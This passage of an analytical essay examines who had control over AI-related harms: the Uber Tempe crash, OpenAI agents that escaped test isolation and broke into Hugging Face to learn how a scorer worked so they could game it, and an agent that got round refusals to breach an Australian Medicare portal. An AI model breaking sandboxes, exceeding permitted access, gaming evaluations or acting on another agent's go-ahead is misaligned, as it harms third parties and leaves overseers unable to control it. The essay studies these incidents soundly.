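Baum and colleagues think the record suggests that current agents don't meet their proposal's demands. They say that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent requires control in advance, and nobody can yet provide that control, people should wait before using the agent.

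### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. Among other things, an overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override it, and bring it to a safe halt. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

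These abilities mostly correspond to epistemic access and causal power. It is harder to require by law that an overseer pay attention or care. Baum and colleagues argue that control exercised in advance is compatible with Article 14. They add that it may be necessary for AI agents, because the law requires effective oversight and watching each action won't be effective. They leave open whether an agent that falls short of their standard would break the law, since that depends on the case.

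None of these duties applies as of October 2026. An amending law has moved the start date of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

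## Assessing who had control in actual cases

AI systems have already done things that nobody wanted, so investigators must work out who was in control without waiting for those rules to take effect. The accounts of control suggest five questions to ask about any such case.

- Who could have prevented the outcome, and knew how?
- Whose goals was the system reliably serving?
- Did its behaviour vary with the reasons that mattered?
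- How much control did the risk call for?
- Who must answer, and for what?

The answers may point to different people. They may also depend on which outcome we ask about, so an investigator should specify the outcome first.

### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

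The car approached at 45 miles an hour, and its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, enough time to travel more than 110 metres at that speed. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking was specified to handle. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to do that. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

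The operator could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB found that if she had been attentive, she would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She also knew how, since she only had to watch the road and brake if anyone was in the way. But Uber could also have prevented it by keeping the car off public roads, as could the pedestrian by staying on the kerb. An investigator who asks only who could have prevented the crash will therefore have no way to choose among them.

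How reliably the operator could have stopped the car for a pedestrian is harder to judge, because it depends on what we assume about her attention. She would have succeeded nearly every time if she was watching the road, but less often, perhaps much less often, if her attention varied as people's attention does when they seldom have to intervene. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective measures against it.

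A review of documented accidents involving partly automated vehicles found a similar mismatch between the responsibility people assign to a human and her ability to do the job. The mismatch appears when we ask whether the person in the driver's seat can actually perform the role she has been given, as meaningful human control requires. We would miss it if we looked only at operational control, since she can reach the wheel and the brake.

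The car was on its second loop of an established test route, so until the crash it was doing what Uber wanted. Uber presumably also wanted it not to hit anyone, but the car didn't reliably serve that goal, because it responded poorly to a person in the road. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how software can misread a scene. The software might assign an 83 percent chance that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it might assign a 26 percent chance to a pedestrian and 67 percent to a road sign.

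The software misread the scene, and a decision by its designers kept it from braking hard even after it had determined that a crash was imminent. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the car was by then receptive to the danger but not reactive to it.

An experimental car on a public road at night can easily kill someone, so the risk called for a lot of control. The NTSB reasoned that Uber should have expected such a car to fail, and that the danger of those failures depended on the car's safeguards. Uber left a control gap before the crash by switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, it made both available again while its software was driving, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

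The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. In the crash during Uber's testing in Arizona, it found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. These findings are easy to misread as a ranking of fault.

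Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of the woman's family.

Accounts of control disagree about how much the operator had. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she had guidance control over the death, because she would presumably have looked up if her supervisor had been in the car, and the woman would probably have lived if the operator had been watching. She had much less control if we measure it by how reliably she would have prevented the death as her attention varied. She and Uber can both be at fault. The first assessment seems the better guide to whether she was to blame for using her phone, and the second to whether Uber should have relied on one person's attention.

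### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran many copies as separate agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. It also left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to see what the models were capable of. The agents got around the isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data.

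OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

The attack on Hugging Face served neither OpenAI's goals nor the agents'. OpenAI wanted to measure how good the models were at finding and exploiting weaknesses, while the agents were trying to pass the test by any means that worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because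 they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating. The agents had some control, by Shepherd's measure, over whether they got into Hugging Face, but the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

No single agent could have prevented the attack. Some refused to take part, and it went ahead without them. OpenAI's staff were in a much better position to prevent it, and they had several warnings.

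- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to one of the cybersecurity tests, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required.
- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage. OpenAI removed the weaknesses it had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

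The attack came from runs that OpenAI started in July, so stopping the June test alone would not have prevented it. The decision to resume testing seems more important. Whoever could have kept the tests off had the power to prevent the attack, and needed no special knowledge to do so, just as the pharmacist needed none to stop the pump.

They lacked a good enough reason to give up the tests. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response didn't know in early July that the message board existed, or realise how significant the agents' communication was. The May team had seen some of that communication, but its knowledge seems not to have reached the people who needed it.

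OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Agents that wrote that they shouldn't

It is less clear whether the agents responded to moral reasons. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but joined anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of them soon took part. One agent stopped because it had no authorisation, then carried on after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" and gave it six minutes.

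A few agents did act on the reasons against the attack, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. This is a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. If the agents that refused and the agents that joined ran on the same kind of mechanism, those that joined could have refused too, and they come close to having guidance control. They would still fail the ownership condition, since nothing in their history resembles growing up and coming to accept praise and blame. It is also uncertain how much we can infer about what an agent recognises from its calling something unethical.

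There is better evidence that OpenAI had control over how the agents behaved. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. If a cause is something that makes a difference, as List holds, then OpenAI's choice of set-up was a cause of what the agents did, even though nobody at OpenAI chose the attack.

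As a group, the agents seem closer to Collins's plastics lobby, whose members react to one another, than to a company that can bear blame. No procedure settled what the group as a whole would do, and agents ignored requests to pause and got in the way of each other's work. Some of their behavior could still suggest group control. They developed signals for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active. When another agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner for access, and raised an ethical concern about doing so, the idea was rejected.

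OpenAI had deliberately removed some of the safeguards around the models, so they needed unusually strong external control. The company already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring for its investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

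OpenAI accepts that the incident should never have happened, and it clearly owes Hugging Face an explanation. Whether anyone at OpenAI was to blame depends on how staff should have interpreted the warnings at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. No outsider has settled this, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and internal investigation.

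### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read some files that weren't public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

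The agent had first met with refusals. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The refusals affected what the agent did, since it looked for a way round them, but they should have made it stop. So a system can be sensitive to the right fact and still fail the tracking condition by responding to it in the wrong way.

OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by keeping the agent off the live internet. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could have prevented it by fixing the weakness, but didn't know about it. That may be a poor excuse, because OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to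 detect the breach.

The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, but how much control OpenAI should have had depends on the risk. It was partly luck that this website held no patient records, and nothing suggests that the agent would have stopped if there had been any.

The accounts disagree about whether OpenAI had control over the intrusion. OpenAI had the power to prevent it. If an organisation can have guidance control, OpenAI had that too, though only in the weak sense in which the nurse had it over the overdose. It decided to run the test for ordinary reasons, and the intrusion would not have happened without the test. But OpenAI wanted the agent to find an answer by permitted means, and couldn't rely on it to do so. By the standard of reliable success, OpenAI had little control over how the agent got its information.

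### Three months of silence

Telling the Australian government was a separate outcome. The dates come mainly from official emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and they divide the delay into three periods. (The breach happened on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.)

| Period | Length | Who knew | Who could have shortened it |
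|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody | OpenAI, by reviewing its records sooner, or Services Australia, by noticing the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI, then Services Australia | Mainly Services Australia, though OpenAI could have contacted senior officials |

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the second period may have been a little longer. OpenAI had control during that period on all three accounts, because it could have told the government whenever it chose, would have succeeded in almost any conditions, and was weighing reasons for and against. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

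That might have justified a few days. Kwon gave a similar explanation to a parliamentary inquiry, but he also said that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it. The duty to report was more pressing because nobody else was likely to tell the government.

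In the last period, control was divided between OpenAI and officials. OpenAI sent its message to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's security staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident low-impact and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office didn't hear about it until 19 September. OpenAI couldn't make officials act quickly, but it could have chosen a channel they were less likely to overlook.

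OpenAI is therefore easier to blame for the delay than for the intrusion, because we know that during those 29 days it had the information and a way to pass it on. To blame it for the intrusion, we would have to show that it should have foreseen what the agent might do. The signs its staff saw in late May are some evidence that it should have, though they came from different tests.

OpenAI seems to have faced no legal consequences so far. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law. It adds that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of a formal report doesn't show that no crime took place. In September the deputy prime minister had said the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law.

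In November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, including one that corresponds to each outcome. For the delay, it will consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a set time. For the intrusion, it will consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, describes it as applying to companies that develop a model that does harm and don't take reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

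Such an offence would resemble Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view that enablers must close control gaps. A prosecutor would have to show what steps were reasonable, but not that anyone at the company wanted the agent to break in. Which steps were reasonable is much the same question as how much control the risk called for. It is hard to tell how the review answered that question in this case because, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government released the recommendations but not the findings.

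### Who supplies the facts

An assessment of who had control can't be more reliable than the evidence it is based on. An independent federal agency collected the evidence in the Tempe case, but most of what the public knows about the warnings in the Hugging Face case comes from OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from them.

METR took no payment for its investigation apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It says that OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though nothing important was removed without a note saying so. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to study, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also say they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some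 drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

These limits matter more for questions about OpenAI's staff than for questions about the agents. METR had the agents' messages and transcripts, which gave it good evidence of what they did and wrote, but it had no mandate to examine what OpenAI's staff knew or could have stopped. METR has since argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

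### How blame affects judgements of control

Even with a complete record, people may misjudge how much control someone had. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. The first member was always human, and the second was either an AI system or another employee. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not identify which member had caused it. Participants rated the first member's responsibility from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being that person.

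| Study | Participants | Whom they rated | With AI partner | With human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | An employee | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4, observers | 601 in both versions | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
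| 4, team members | | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, people held the human more responsible when the partner was an AI system. The effect size is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. (The paper gives two different figures for one of the averages in the second study.)

The pattern is consistent, but the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, and every scenario involved imaginary loans at a bank. The pattern may not be a bias, since someone who thinks that an AI system can't be responsible for anything has a reason to move the slider towards the human. The sliders also covered only the human and the AI system, so a participant who blamed the bank for a badly designed process couldn't say so. In Tempe, the company that designed the process was one of the main candidates for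 blame.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people hold the human more responsible because they see her as more autonomous than the AI system. In the second study, this difference in perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect in a statistical analysis. But participants rated responsibility before autonomy, so some may have judged the human freer because they had already blamed her.

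The psychologist Mark Alicke found evidence that blame can affect such judgements. In a 1992 experiment, people read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or a vial of cocaine. They were more likely to name him as the main cause if he was hiding cocaine, although his motive had no effect on how the cars collided. Alicke later argued that people who want to blame someone also exaggerate how much control that person had. If he is right, an investigator who disapproves of the Tempe operator's phone use may overestimate how easily she could have saved the pedestrian.

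The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over the system. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The term only partly fits the Tempe operator. She was the only person convicted, but she had a clear task, probably had time to carry it out, and was looking at her phone.

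In the two OpenAI cases, public criticism has mostly been of the company. The people closest to the events in the Hugging Face case were probably the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI's technical report doesn't name them and describes the failure as one of process. This protects junior staff from taking all the blame, but also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether anyone senior should have acted.

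Investigators can reduce these distortions by first establishing what each person could see and do at each moment, and only then discussing blame. They could also give two panels the same record but leave the outcome out of one copy. If the panel that knew about the death thought the operator had five seconds to react, and the other panel thought she had two, the difference would show that knowing the outcome had influenced the estimate.
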